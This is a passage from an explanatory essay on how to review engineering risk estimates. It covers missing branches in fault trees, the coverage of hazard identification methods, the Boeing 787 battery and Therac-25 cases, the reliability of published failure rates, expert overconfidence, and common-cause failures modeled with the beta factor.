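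Anyone who noticed that branches were missing would have moved the cases from those branches into "all other problems". College students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of cases in that category and 39% under the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put 46.8% in "all other problems". They put 14% there, so they moved only about a sixth of the cases they should have. Experienced garage mechanics did better, but they increased the category's share only about half as much as they should have.

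The researchers also found that people judged a branch more important when it was presented as two branches. *Support Theory* (1994) proposes more generally that an event seems more probable when its description lists its components separately, and less probable when the description lists the components of the alternatives separately. In the paper's experiments, the effect was weaker when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities.

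The car experiment shows that people's estimates depend heavily on which branches the tree includes, and that practical experience only partly corrects for this. It does not show which group was closer to the truth, because the share treated as correct came from other people's judgments, not from records of why cars fail to start. Those who saw the full tree may also have overrated vandalism because they had just read the word.

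Psychologists have proposed several explanations. People may judge how common a cause is by how easily examples come to mind, and the words "all other problems" bring few to mind (availability). They may be unsure where a cause belongs and put it under a branch they can see (ambiguity). Or they may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three. They varied the cover story to make the tree more or less credible, and observed separately how people thought of causes and how they sorted them. Availability was a broad problem, ambiguity added to it where the causes or categories were unclear, and credibility explained none of the underestimate. If that is right, warning reviewers that a tree may be incomplete won't help much, because they struggle to think of what is missing.

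*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) suggests that asking people to think of specific causes before they give any numbers can backfire. Participants who came up with more causes of failure gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than those who came up with fewer. They seem to have taken the difficulty of thinking of many causes as a sign that such causes were rare. In later experiments, this happened among participants who knew relatively little about the subject, while the more knowledgeable relied on the causes they had recalled. Listing causes is therefore more likely to help engineers than lay people. But the more knowledgeable participants also gave too little to the missing branches, though their error was smaller.

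The fault tree of a new reactor or aircraft is probably harder to review than that of a car. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, argues that experts find errors by recognizing cues. A gate of the wrong type is visible in the tree, but a missing input to an OR gate is not. An expert who calls a tree complete is probably relying on memories of what similar trees typically left out, and these memories help less when the system is the first of its kind.

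### How much the lists leave out

A few researchers have measured the gaps directly. Suokas's 1985 Finnish dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, compared the results of safety analyses with parallel analyses of the same system by other people, the findings of other methods, and actual accidents. *Measuring Hazard Identification*, by Caseley, Guerra and Froome, gives the results for HAZOP. HAZOP found 89% of the hazards within its scope that any of the methods had found (its coverage) and 71% of the hazards that appeared in accident reports (its validity).

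The lower figure is more informative because other methods of analysis probably miss some of the same hazards as HAZOP, so comparing HAZOP with them makes it look more thorough than it is. Teams using the same method also disagreed with each other. Only one of three HAZOP studies had a team that found every hazard the parallel teams found. When the comparison included the events and conditions leading up to the hazards, agreement fell as low as 50%. In one case, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. Suokas attributes omissions partly to the search procedure, which is more like a set of rules of thumb than an algorithm that must check every possibility.

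Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, examined 69 incidents, 51 from seven Finnish process plants and the rest from a data bank. For each incident, they judged whether HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods would have identified the contributing causes if someone had applied them to the whole plant. Validity was 55% overall, 66% for physical causes, 49% for human causes, and 33% for causes in management and information flow. The hardest causes to identify were maintenance errors, operators' misdiagnosis of the process state, and design errors.

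These figures could be wrong in either direction. Suokas and Pyy knew how each incident had happened when they judged whether a method would have caught its causes. Strigini lists hindsight bias, the belief that past events were more predictable than they were, among the common errors of judgment, and it would make 55% too high. But hazards that an analysis identifies early and engineers remove cause no incidents, so a sample of incidents contains a disproportionate number of hazards that are hard to find. That would make 55% too low. The result is not unusual, though. Park and colleagues report that retrospective studies often find that analysts had identified only half of the important scenarios.

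All these percentages count hazards, so they do not measure how much of the failure probability an analysis covers. In the pump example, the analyst found two-thirds of the cut sets but only 18% of the probability. If the missing item had been a one-in-a-million event, the same two-thirds would have covered 99% of the probability. The measurements show that omissions are normal in competent work, but not how much to add to an estimate to account for them.

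Checking a list of failure modes is useful mainly as a guide to where to look for missing ones. Taylor, who studied the completeness of a risk analysis during the construction and operation of a chemical plant, argues in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* (1981) that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated. A list that covers every valve but omits maintenance is probably missing failure modes there, however long it is.

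### Estimating the gap from two lists

If two teams analyze the same system independently, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many hazards both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some animals, tag them and let them go. If half of the animals in a second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about half of the population.

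Caseley and colleagues had an unusual opportunity to try this because the UK Ministry of Defence was paying two contractors to compete to supply the same equipment, intended for a vehicle or other mobile land platform. Both contractors worked from the same user requirement and safety standard. An independent safety auditor compared their hazard lists halfway through the assessment phase, and a second compared them at the end without seeing the first auditor's results.

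If the lists contain N₁ and N₂ hazards, of which N₁₂ are on both, the estimated total is

N = N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂

At the halfway point, the first contractor's list contained 46 hazards and the second's contained 40, with 22 on both. The second contractor had therefore found 48% of the hazards on the first's list. If it had found the same share of all hazards, its 40 would be 48% of the total, and the total would be about 84. The two contractors together had listed 64, so about 20 would be missing from both lists.

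| Comparison | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | In common | Found by at least one | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway, with optional enhancements | 46 | 40 | 22 | 64 | 84 |
| Halfway, without them | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 68 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 47 |

The last row suggests that the contractors had found nearly all the hazards by the end, with each list containing about 85% of them. Caseley and colleagues think that hazard identification may have matured. But finding more hazards should not reduce the estimated total, and the total fell from 68 to 47 even excluding the enhancements, which the customer later dropped. Some of the fall must come from changes to the designs, changes in how the contractors described hazards, or differences between the auditors.

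Matching the hazards requires much judgment. One contractor listed "human error" where the other had three entries for stress, training and technical manuals. If the second auditor had accepted 30 matches instead of 35, the estimated total would have been 55 instead of 47, and the estimated number missing from both lists would have risen from about one to about four.

The formula also assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, of which 40 are obvious and 60 are obscure. Each team finds all the obvious ones and a random tenth of the obscure ones, so each list has 46 entries. The lists share the 40 obvious hazards and, on average, 0.6 of an obscure one. The formula then gives a total of about 52 instead of 100. When some hazards are easier to find than others, the estimate is too low, and two teams with the same blind spots will appear to have found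 every hazard. The contractors had both used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects, so they probably shared some blind spots.

Differences between the designs have the opposite effect. Suppose each design has 40 hazards, 30 of them common to both, and each team finds every hazard in its own design. The formula gives a total of 53 and implies that each team found only 75%, although neither missed any. In the defence study, some of the mismatches at the halfway point came from different design solutions. The two errors may partly cancel, but the lists alone aren't enough to tell which is larger.

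Even so, the comparison found real omissions. One contractor had not listed excessive vibration, and the other had not listed inadequate ventilation. The contractors had spent almost the same time on related tasks (344 and 350 hours), and their safety engineers were qualified and experienced, so carelessness is not an obvious explanation. Few projects can pay for two teams. Caseley and colleagues suggest that others compare their lists with those from earlier projects, or track how many new hazards turn up as work proceeds. If new hazards are still turning up quickly near the end of a project, the list is probably unfinished.

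The contractors also disagreed about how bad the hazards were. They gave the same severity rating to 23 of the 35 hazards that appeared on both final lists. For two hazards, one contractor's rating was "negligible" and the other's was "catastrophic". Differences in design explained most of the disagreements, such as one contractor's use of more toxic materials. But a listed hazard can still have almost no influence on the analysis if someone underestimates its effects.

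### The Boeing 787 battery

On January 7, 2013, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines Boeing 787 parked at a gate in Boston. A lithium-ion battery for the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity, was on fire. Nine days later, a battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways flight in Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the Boston fire, and its report, *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), compares the fire with the safety assessment Boeing made before the aircraft entered service.

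Boeing had estimated that a battery cell would vent, releasing its contents under pressure, about once in 10 million flight hours. When the two batteries failed, the whole fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours. At the predicted rate, about 0.005 events would be expected in that time, and the chance of two or more was about 1 in 74,000. The observed rate was one per 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the prediction. Two events give only a rough estimate of the rate, but even the low end of the 90% range, one per 146,000 hours, is almost 70 times the prediction.

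Boeing's assessment listed the failure mode that caused the Boston fire, a short circuit inside a cell, as one of several causes of venting without fire. It treated overcharging as the only known cause of venting with fire, and Boeing added design requirements to keep the chance of overcharging below one in a billion flight hours. The Boston battery was not overcharged. One cell short-circuited and overheated, and the heat spread to the other seven.

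The belief that a short circuit would affect only one cell came from a test in November 2006. The battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, drove a steel nail into a cell to short-circuit it. The cell heated up and released smoke, but the neighboring cells did not vent. GS Yuasa tested only one preproduction battery, at the temperature of a typical flight instead of the battery's maximum of 158°F. It also left the battery case ungrounded, although the case would be grounded on the aircraft.

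After the incidents, Japanese investigators repeated the test on three batteries. The overheating spread in the two with grounded cases, one of them at only 86°F, but not in the one with an ungrounded case. But the NTSB and the testing company UL got it to spread to every cell of an ungrounded battery at the maximum temperature. The 2006 result may well have been correct for its test conditions, but Boeing applied it to conditions the test had not covered.

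The predicted rate had a similar weakness. GS Yuasa based it on about 14,000 industrial cells of similar design, none of which had failed. The NTSB accepted that this statistical method was normal practice for parts used under similar stresses, but found no documented comparison of industrial and aircraft operating conditions, which include repeated changes of altitude for cells on aircraft. If aircraft use causes a type of failure that industrial use does not, a perfect industrial record provides little evidence about how often it will occur. At the factory, investigators found that welding produced loose debris and that inspections could not reliably detect debris or wrinkles inside the cells, either of which could lead to a short circuit.

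Boeing engineers acting for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the agency's own engineers reviewed the assessment several times without noticing the problem. The FAA knew that lithium-ion batteries were especially prone to internal failures that could make them overheat uncontrollably. However, Boeing's analysis did not state its assumption that a short circuit would stay within one cell, so the reviewers did not see it written down and could not challenge it. The NTSB recommended that the FAA train its engineers to make sure applicants identify and justify such assumptions.

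Boeing's redesign included changes to make short circuits less likely and insulation to stop heat from spreading between cells. Boeing also put the battery in a sealed steel enclosure with a duct to the outside of the aircraft. The enclosure is meant to contain a battery failure whatever starts it, so its usefulness depends much less on whether anyone has listed every cause.

### Failure modes discovered in operation

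Boeing could have found the battery's weakness with better tests. In other cases, engineers don't learn that a failure mode exists until it occurs. *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety* (Wortman and Kee, 2022) describes an example from Unit 1 of the South Texas Project, a nuclear power station. In December 1995, an electrical fault shut the reactor down from full power, and 3 of its 57 control rods stopped less than three inches above the bottom of the core.

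Operators had tested the rods after the last refueling, and the rods had passed. The test timed each rod's fall only from its release until it began to brake, so it did not cover the last part of the fall. Engineers found that fuel assemblies could begin to buckle after time in the reactor, which slowed the rods in that last part. Nobody had known this could happen in a reactor of this type. The reactor still shut down safely because its design had enough margin.

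Wortman and Kee argue that a PRA's estimates are always optimistic because it cannot include failure modes that nobody has discovered. The premise is hard to dispute, and an omission always lowers an estimate. But the conclusion goes too far, because an analyst can leave out some causes and still overestimate the total by assigning excessive failure rates to the rest, as NASA's analysts apparently did for Apollo.

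They also argue that nobody can calculate the probability of an undiscovered failure mode. This is true of any particular one, since an analyst can't assign a number to something that isn't on the list. But engineers can count how often a type of machine has had unexpected problems and use that to estimate the overall rate of future ones. Feynman's estimate for the shuttle's main engines allowed for unexpected problems in this way, and a margin for unlisted causes follows the same reasoning.

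## Checking the failure rates assigned to parts

Even a complete list of failure modes gives a wrong estimate if the rates are wrong, as Boeing's rate for venting battery cells was. Anyone judging an estimate therefore needs to know where each rate came from.

### Where the rates come from

*Reliability Guidelines on Failure Rates for Space Electrical, Electromechanical, and Electronic (EEE)* (Kosinski, Schow and colleagues, 2024) ranks sources of failure rates for spacecraft electronics in much the same order as NASA's fault tree handbook, with records of the same part in service first. It suggests expert judgment mainly for parts that no records, tests or reliability handbooks cover. Operating records reflect real handling and conditions, including those nobody thought to test.

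However, such records often contain few failures. If a pump has failed to start 3 times in 300 attempts, the best estimate is 1 in 100, but the 90% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 370 to 1 in 39. Records may also come from parts that were used differently, as when the 787 estimate relied on data from industrial cells. Some manufacturers publish only the last five years of data, which leaves out failures from when the product was new.

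Accelerated tests are the usual source for chips, which may take decades to fail in normal use. Manufacturers run hundreds of them hot, often for about 1,000 hours, and convert the result to normal temperatures with the Arrhenius formula. Each hour of testing counts as

AF = e^[(E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

hours of use, where T₁ is the temperature in use and T₂ the temperature in the test (both in kelvins), and k is Boltzmann's constant. E, the activation energy, represents how strongly heat speeds up the failure. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, an hour at 125°C counts as 156 hours at 46°C.

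Kosinski and colleagues describe a memory chip whose manufacturer gave a failure rate of 27 per billion hours. Because this might have been too optimistic, engineers tested 150 chips for 720 hours, a third of them at each of 125°C, 135°C and 150°C. None failed. With E assumed to be 0.7, the test was equivalent to 33.6 million chip-hours at 46°C. When a test produces no failures, engineers by convention quote the failure rate that would have given it a 60% chance of producing at least one. Here that rate is 0.916 divided by 33.6 million hours, or 27 per billion hours. Kosinski and colleagues treat the match as confirming the manufacturer's figure.

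The match is weak evidence because, when no chip fails, the calculated rate depends only on the amount of testing and the assumed activation energy. If the engineers had tested 300 chips and none had failed, they would have calculated about 14 failures per billion hours. If the activation energy were really 0.5, their original test would support a rate no better than 144 failures per billion hours. Heat also doesn't speed up every kind of failure, and it can cause some that would never occur in normal use.

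Handbooks supply rates for parts that have neither operating records nor tests. The best known is MIL-HDBK-217, a US military handbook for electronics that dates from the 1960s and was last revised in 1995. For a common type of transistor, the formula is

λ = λ_b × π_T × π_R × π_S × π_Q × π_E

where λ_b is a base failure rate and the other terms adjust it for temperature, power rating, voltage, quality and environment. The analyst needs little more than a parts list and can compare two designs before anyone has built either. But the base rates come from fitting curves to old failure data, and the formula assumes that a part's failure rate stays constant with age.

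### Targets reported as estimates

Sometimes a rate comes from none of these sources but began as a requirement. Suppose the owner of the plant in the pump example had demanded that cooling fail on no more than 1 demand in 9,000. An engineer could meet this by allowing the start signal 1 failure in 100,000 demands and each pump 1 in 100. The contract for the pumps then specifies 1 in 100, and the supplier repeats it on the datasheet. An analyst copies that rate into the fault tree and calculates that cooling will fail on 1 demand in 9,000, so the plant appears to meet its requirement even though nobody has tested a pump.

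Electronics contracts also encourage engineers to work backward from a target. According to Kosinski and colleagues, these contracts often state a required probability of success, and contractors commonly use MIL-HDBK-217 to show that a design complies. *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217* (Peter, Das and Pecht, 2015) quotes a 1993 complaint that engineers often used the handbook's rates as "a reverse engineering tool to meet reliability goals". The adjustment factors make this easy. For one commercial chip, the handbook's quality factor is 10, but a later supplement suggests 1, so the choice changes the predicted failure rate tenfold. NASA managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 for the shuttle may also have been a goal, as Feynman suspected.

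A reviewer can usually tell whether a part's failure rate is really a target by asking how many failures there were, and in how many hours or demands. Even "none in 2,000 hours" is an answer, whereas a target can be traced only to a specification. It is also suspicious if the parts' combined failure rate only just meets the requirement, or if a part's rate stayed the same when its design changed.

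### How handbook predictions compared with field data

Peter and colleagues compare predicted and measured times between failures for a range of commercial equipment. They give both figures in hours for nine products. Two of these, an aircraft audio selector and an air control unit, failed more often than predicted. The other seven ran 4 to 12 times as long between failures as predicted. For example, an office workstation averaged 92,000 hours between failures, against a prediction of 7,800.

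Predictions for military systems have instead been too optimistic. *Reliability Predictions* (Jais, Werner and Das, 2013) collected contractors' predictions and later results from agencies across the US Department of Defense. In every case, the predicted time between failures was longer than the demonstrated time, by factors from 1.2 to 218.

A test of competing designs for an army radio in 1987 produced errors in both directions.

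| Manufacturer | Predicted hours between failures | Observed hours | Predicted ÷ observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 811 | 98 | 8.3 |
| B | 1,269 | 74 | 17 |
| C | 1,845 | 2,174 | 0.85 |
| D | 2,000 | 624 | 3.2 |
| E | 2,000 | 51 | 39 |
| F | 2,304 | 6,903 | 0.33 |
| G | 2,450 | 472 | 5.2 |
| H | 2,840 | 1,160 | 2.4 |
| I | 3,080 | 3,612 | 0.85 |

The predictions differed by less than a factor of 4, while the radios' actual failure rates differed by a factor of 135. Peter and colleagues conclude that the predictions were misleading even as a ranking. That is a little harsh, because the predicted and actual rankings have a correlation of about 0.5, although with nine radios this could easily be chance. Radios D and E had the same prediction, but one failed every 26 days of running and the other every two days.

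Two opposite errors probably explain much of this pattern. The handbook covers only parts, which caused 22% of the failures of electronic systems in one survey cited by Peter and colleagues and 16% in another. The rest came from causes such as design, manufacturing and software. Even if the rates for all the parts were correct, their sum would therefore understate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 4.5 to 6. But the handbook's rates are often too high, because parts have improved since its data were collected. A user can't tell from the prediction which error is larger.

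Predictions can become absurdly pessimistic when analysts extend the formulas to newer technology. An early version of the handbook, extended from 4-kilobit to 64-kilobit memory chips, predicted a failure every 13 seconds. Kosinski and colleagues applied the current version to an imaginary circuit card with 100 parts and got 20,800 failures per billion hours, or one every five and a half years. Four identical USB chips accounted for 92% of this total because each has far more logic gates than the handbook's tables cover. With newer sources for each part, the total fell to 190, or one failure every 600 years. Because the card is imaginary, nobody can check either figure against actual failures. Kosinski and colleagues leave it to future work to compare the old and new methods with records from orbit.

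Some results have been better. *Reliability Prediction of Automotive Electronics* compares predictions from an earlier version of the handbook with field data for eight modules used in cars. The predictions ranged from 39% too low to 107% too high. Being within a factor of about two is good for this kind of estimate.

General Motors stopped using the handbook in 1996, and a US Army regulation bars it from requests for bids. But in 2008, 80% of respondents to a Navy survey still used it. No single method has replaced it. Telcordia SR-332, written for telecommunications equipment, and 217Plus, a successor funded by the Department of Defense, keep the same general approach but let users add their own test and field data. FIDES, a French guide, also accounts for how parts fail and how well a company controls its processes, so it is hard to use early in a design.

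Peter and colleagues would replace all such handbooks with "physics of failure", in which engineers model a specific process, such as a solder joint cracking as it repeatedly heats and cools. This shows a designer what to change, which a single failure rate can't do. But engineers must know the loads a part will meet, and it is difficult to combine many such models into a rate for a whole system. Kosinski and colleagues recommend choosing the best available evidence separately for each part, which lets a reviewer check the source of each rate.

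### Disk drives

Disk drives are a good test of manufacturers' figures because customers run so many of them. Schroeder and Gibson collected replacement records for about 100,000 drives at supercomputing sites and internet companies. The datasheets implied that between 0.58% and 0.88% would fail each year. Among drives within their nominal five-year lifetime, customers replaced an average of 3.01% a year, 3.4 times the higher figure. The rate for different groups of drives ranged from 0.5% to 13.5%. Network Computing's *The Truth About Storage Reliability* reports that a Google study also found failure rates several times higher than datasheets implied.

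Part of the gap exists because customers and manufacturers define failure differently. A customer may replace a drive because it takes too long to read some data, while the manufacturer tests the same drive and finds it healthy. One manufacturer reported finding no fault in 43% of its returned drives. If that share applied to all the replaced drives, the average failure rate would fall to 1.7%, which is still about twice the highest datasheet rate.

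The definition of failure can also make the observed rate too low. One site replaced 11,000 drives after many of them made errors when writing data, and the manufacturer eventually agreed that a lubricant had broken down. Schroeder and Gibson's data do not include these replacements as failures.

Operating conditions probably explain some of the rest. Manufacturers assume certain temperatures, workloads and handling in their tests, and conditions in a data center may not match. At one site, expensive drives were replaced at nearly the same rate as cheaper ones generally considered less reliable. This suggests that the conditions they shared mattered more than the differences between the drives.

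A drive's failure rate also depends on its age, but the datasheet gives a single rate, as if drives spent their working lives on the flat part of the bathtub curve. In a system that Schroeder and Gibson followed for five years, the replacement rate rose each year, reaching 7 to 10 times the datasheet rate in the fourth and fifth years. There was little sign of the expected early failures. A buyer who compared the first year's replacements with the datasheet would have found no discrepancy.

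Newer drives fail less often. Backblaze (2026), a cloud storage company that publishes its records, reported a failure rate of 1.36% for 2025 across 344,196 drives, down from 1.57% in 2024. Its lifetime rate has stayed near 1.30%. But manufacturers have also raised their claims, and now commonly quote a mean time between failures of 2,500,000 hours for large data-center drives, which implies a failure rate of 0.35% a year. Backblaze's 2025 rate is about four times that, so the gap is roughly as wide as it was in 2007. The comparison is approximate because Backblaze also runs older models with lower reliability ratings.

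### The Therac-25

The disk manufacturers at least based their figures on tests, but analysts have sometimes assigned failure rates to software with no visible basis. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

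The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. Making X-rays took about 100 times more beam current, and a turntable had to put the right equipment in the beam's path. The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent a mismatch between the beam and the equipment. On the Therac-25, AECL relied mostly on software to prevent this.

AECL's March 1983 fault tree left out software errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them and programs do not wear out. The tree included computer failures, but apparently only those caused by faulty hardware or random disturbances. It assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode". Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number.

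After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault. They suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position, so they changed the switch system and the related software. AECL then told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved "by at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of at least 100,000. Leveson and Turner guess that someone had multiplied the small probability of a switch failure by the probabilities that other safeguards would fail. That calculation would be relevant only if the switch had caused the accident, and they think the cause was probably software.

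Four of the six overdoses happened after this change. The first of these was in Yakima, Washington, in December 1985, when a patient developed striped burns on her hip. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed the machine could be responsible, partly because of the claimed improvement. They considered a reaction to chemotherapy and X-rayed her heating pad. Their trust in the unsupported number therefore delayed the discovery that it was wrong.

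In March and April 1986, two patients in Tyler, Texas, received fatal radiation overdoses. Both times, the operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. If she finished editing within about eight seconds, while the software was setting the magnets, part of the program did not register the change. The first patient was due to receive 180 rads and may have received 16,500 to 25,000. Leveson and Turner report that the hospital had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the overdoses. The operator had become faster with practice, which changed the operational profile even though the software was the same.

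If AECL meant its 4 × 10⁻⁹ for selecting the wrong mode as a probability per treatment, the true probability was at least 300 times higher. Even if all eleven machines had given 100 treatments every day for four years, which is surely too many, the two Tyler overdoses alone would amount to about one in 800,000 treatments.

The Therac-20 contained the same software fault. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, the fault tripped fuses and breakers as often as three times a week when new students used the machine, because they made unusual editing mistakes. No one was hurt, because the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

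AECL later included software in its analysis and assigned every software event the same rate, 10⁻⁴ per hour. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* compares this to giving every possible failure of a car the same rate. The more useful result was a recommendation to add hardware interlocks, which made the machine's safety depend less on the estimated software failure rate.

### Tests of expert confidence

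When an expert supplies a failure rate, a reviewer needs to know how far to trust the expert's range around it. Hynes and Vanmarcke (1976), in *Reliability of Embankment Performance Predictions*, asked seven leading geotechnical engineers how high an embankment on clay could be built before it failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it. If the ranges had been sound and the errors independent, the chance of this would have been 1 in 128. But all seven engineers were predicting the same event from the same soil data, so their errors were probably related, and the result is weaker evidence than seven independent predictions would be.

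Physicists measuring constants have made similar mistakes, even though they have better data and good reason to state their uncertainty carefully. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, compared historical measurements with later, more accurate values and found that the stated uncertainties were consistently too small. For example, the recommended value for the speed of light in 1941 was 299,776 kilometers per second, give or take 4. The accepted value is now 299,792, so the error was four times the stated uncertainty.

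An engineer who has read a thick file on a pump may feel much surer of its failure rate without knowing it any better. In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), Oskamp gave 32 people, including eight clinical psychologists, a patient's case history in four installments, and asked them the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him after each one. Between the first installment and the last, their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, but their accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%, when guessing would have given 20%. The history may not have contained the answers, and the result may not carry over to engineers.

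Overconfidence of this size would matter a great deal in a fault tree. Suppose an expert gives a failure rate with an error factor of 3, but the true rate falls within such ranges only half the time instead of 90%. Under the lognormal distribution that analysts usually assume, the correct error factor would be about 15.

Training makes people somewhat better at judging how sure they should be. In *Training for Calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people answer hundreds of questions, state how sure they were and see how often they had been right. Most of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to some similar tasks and not at all to others. Weather forecasters, who learn the next day whether it rained, are often well calibrated, but an engineer estimating a rate of one in a million per year will never get that kind of feedback.

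Another approach is to give more weight to experts who have shown good judgment. In Roger Cooke's method, experts first give ranges for quantities in their field that the analyst already knows. The analyst scores how often the ranges contain the true value and how narrow they are, then uses the scores to weight the experts' other answers. Engineers suspected that the official models overstated some failure probabilities for dikes along the Rhine, so Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and Kok applied the method to those dikes in *Expert judgment-based reliability analysis of the Dutch flood defense system*. In *Expert judgments calibration and combination for assessment of river levee failure probability*, weighting reduced the variability of the estimate for a levee. But a less variable estimate is not necessarily more accurate, and levees fail too rarely for anyone to check.

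The test questions allow a better check. *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) used some of the questions in 33 studies to set the experts' weights and the rest to test them. In 26 of the studies, weighting beat a simple average on a score that combined accuracy with the narrowness of the ranges. The advantage came from narrower ranges, and the simple average was more accurate. A simple average may therefore be the safer choice for a safety estimate, where a range that is too narrow is more dangerous than one that is too wide. Weighting also needs more than two or three test questions, because so few cannot distinguish a good expert from a lucky one.

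### What a wrong rate does to the pump example

Disk drives failed about three times as often as their datasheets implied, so a threefold error in a pump's rate is quite plausible. If each pump fails to start on 3 demands in 100 instead of 1, the total becomes

P(loss of cooling) ≈ (0.03 × 0.03) + 0.00001 = 0.00091

That is about 1 in 1,100, or roughly eight times the original estimate of 1 in 9,000. The two pumps' failure probabilities are multiplied together, so tripling each one makes their product nine times larger. The total rises by slightly less because the start signal's share has not changed. With three pumps in parallel, the same mistake would make the pumps' share 27 times larger.

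Even if the pump's breakdown rate is right, the estimate can be wrong because the pumps are tested less often than the analyst assumed. The original probability of 0.01 was based on 28 breakdowns per million hours and a test every 30 days. If technicians test the pumps only every 90 days, a breakdown goes unnoticed for three times as long, and the probability rises to 0.03. A reviewer should therefore check maintenance records as well as the source of the breakdown rate.

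A threefold error in the start signal's rate would matter much less, raising the original total by 18%. The pumps' rates also matter less once the analyst has added the blocked intake. Tripling them then raises the total from 0.00061 to 0.00141, a factor of 2.3.

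## Checking whether backups can fail together

Even if the failure rates are correct, multiplying the two pumps' failure probabilities gives the right probability of losing both only if the pumps fail independently. In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables several parts that should back each other up. For example, a technician may put the wrong grease in both pumps, or the room they share may flood.

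### How much depends on independence

Independence lets an analyst derive a tiny probability from several moderately small ones. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give an example in which three separately written versions of a program control a system on which lives depend. The versions run once a second and vote, so the system fails only when at least two of them fail on the same input. Each version fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, the probability that a given input defeats the system is

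3 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 3 × 10⁻¹²

because there are three possible pairs. Over the 3,600 inputs in an hour, this comes to about 1 in 100 million.

If the versions don't fail independently, the same data are consistent with any hourly probability of system failure from 0 to about 1 in 100. The probability would be 0 if no two versions ever failed on the same input. Butler and Finelli get the upper limit by assuming that the system fails whenever any one version does. But a system failure requires at least two versions to fail, so the limit should be about half that, or 1 in 185. If all three versions always failed together because of a shared fault, the probability would be 1 in 280, more than 300,000 times the figure for independent versions. Testing may not reveal the difference, because versions that fail together once in 100,000 hours would probably not do so during a year of tests.

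Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume that parts break down physically independently of each other if they have separate enclosures and power supplies, electrical isolation and enough shielding from their surroundings. Many backups have less protection. A pump and its backup often come from the same factory and stand in the same room, and the same technicians service both.

### The beta factor

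The most widely used correction is the beta-factor model, which Zitrou (2006), in *Exploring a Bayesian Approach for Structural Modelling of Common Cause Failures*, traces to work by Fleming in 1975. The analyst divides a part's failures into those that affect it alone and those whose cause disables every part in the group. Beta (β) is the share of its failures that have such a common cause. For two pumps that each fail with probability p,

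P(both pumps fail) ≈ [(1 − β) × p]² + β × p

The squared term is the chance that both pumps fail separately on the same demand. The last term is the chance of a shared failure, and it is much larger because the analyst doesn't multiply it by a second small probability. In the pump example, p is 0.01. If 10% of pump failures are shared, the total becomes

P(loss of cooling) ≈ 0.009² + 0.001 + 0.00001 = 0.0011

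That is about 1 in 900, ten times the original estimate. Shared failures make up 92% of the total, even though nine out of ten failures of each pump affect only that pump. In the fault tree, the shared failure goes directly under the top OR gate, as the blocked intake did.

The correction also changes which improvements are worth making. If the pumps failed independently, adding a third would cut their share of the estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. With a β of 10%, a third pump would cut the total by only 7%, because in the model a shared cause disables all three. Halving β would cut the total by 45%. Errors in the pumps' failure rate matter less, since tripling the rate now multiplies the total by 3.4 instead of 8.

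The model assumes that a shared cause disables every part, which makes it pessimistic for large groups. A bad batch of bearings, for example, might stop only two pumps out of four. Zitrou describes more elaborate models that give a separate probability to each possible number of simultaneous failures. These need more data about rare events, and they make no difference when there are only two pumps.

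Beta should cover only the shared causes that do not have their own branch in the fault tree. The blocked intake already has one, so including blockages in β would count them twice. With the intake in its own branch and a β of 10% for the other shared causes, the probability of failure in the pump example is 0.0016, or about 1 in 630.

### Where beta values come from

Some values of β come from checklists. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has about 40 yes-or-no questions on topics such as physical separation, training and environmental testing. The analyst scores the answers and converts the score to a β, which is between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. The UK nuclear industry uses the Unified Partial Method, which scores a system on eight similar factors. Zitrou points out that this method relies heavily on expert judgment but gives a single value with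 no uncertainty range.

Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, looked for shared failures in about 12,000 maintenance reports from six Norwegian oil and gas installations, which they reviewed with staff who knew the equipment. They concentrated on dangerous failures that stay hidden until someone tests the equipment or needs it. Their suggested values of β range from 11% to 20%, depending on the type of equipment, whereas the industry's data handbook gave 5% to 7%.

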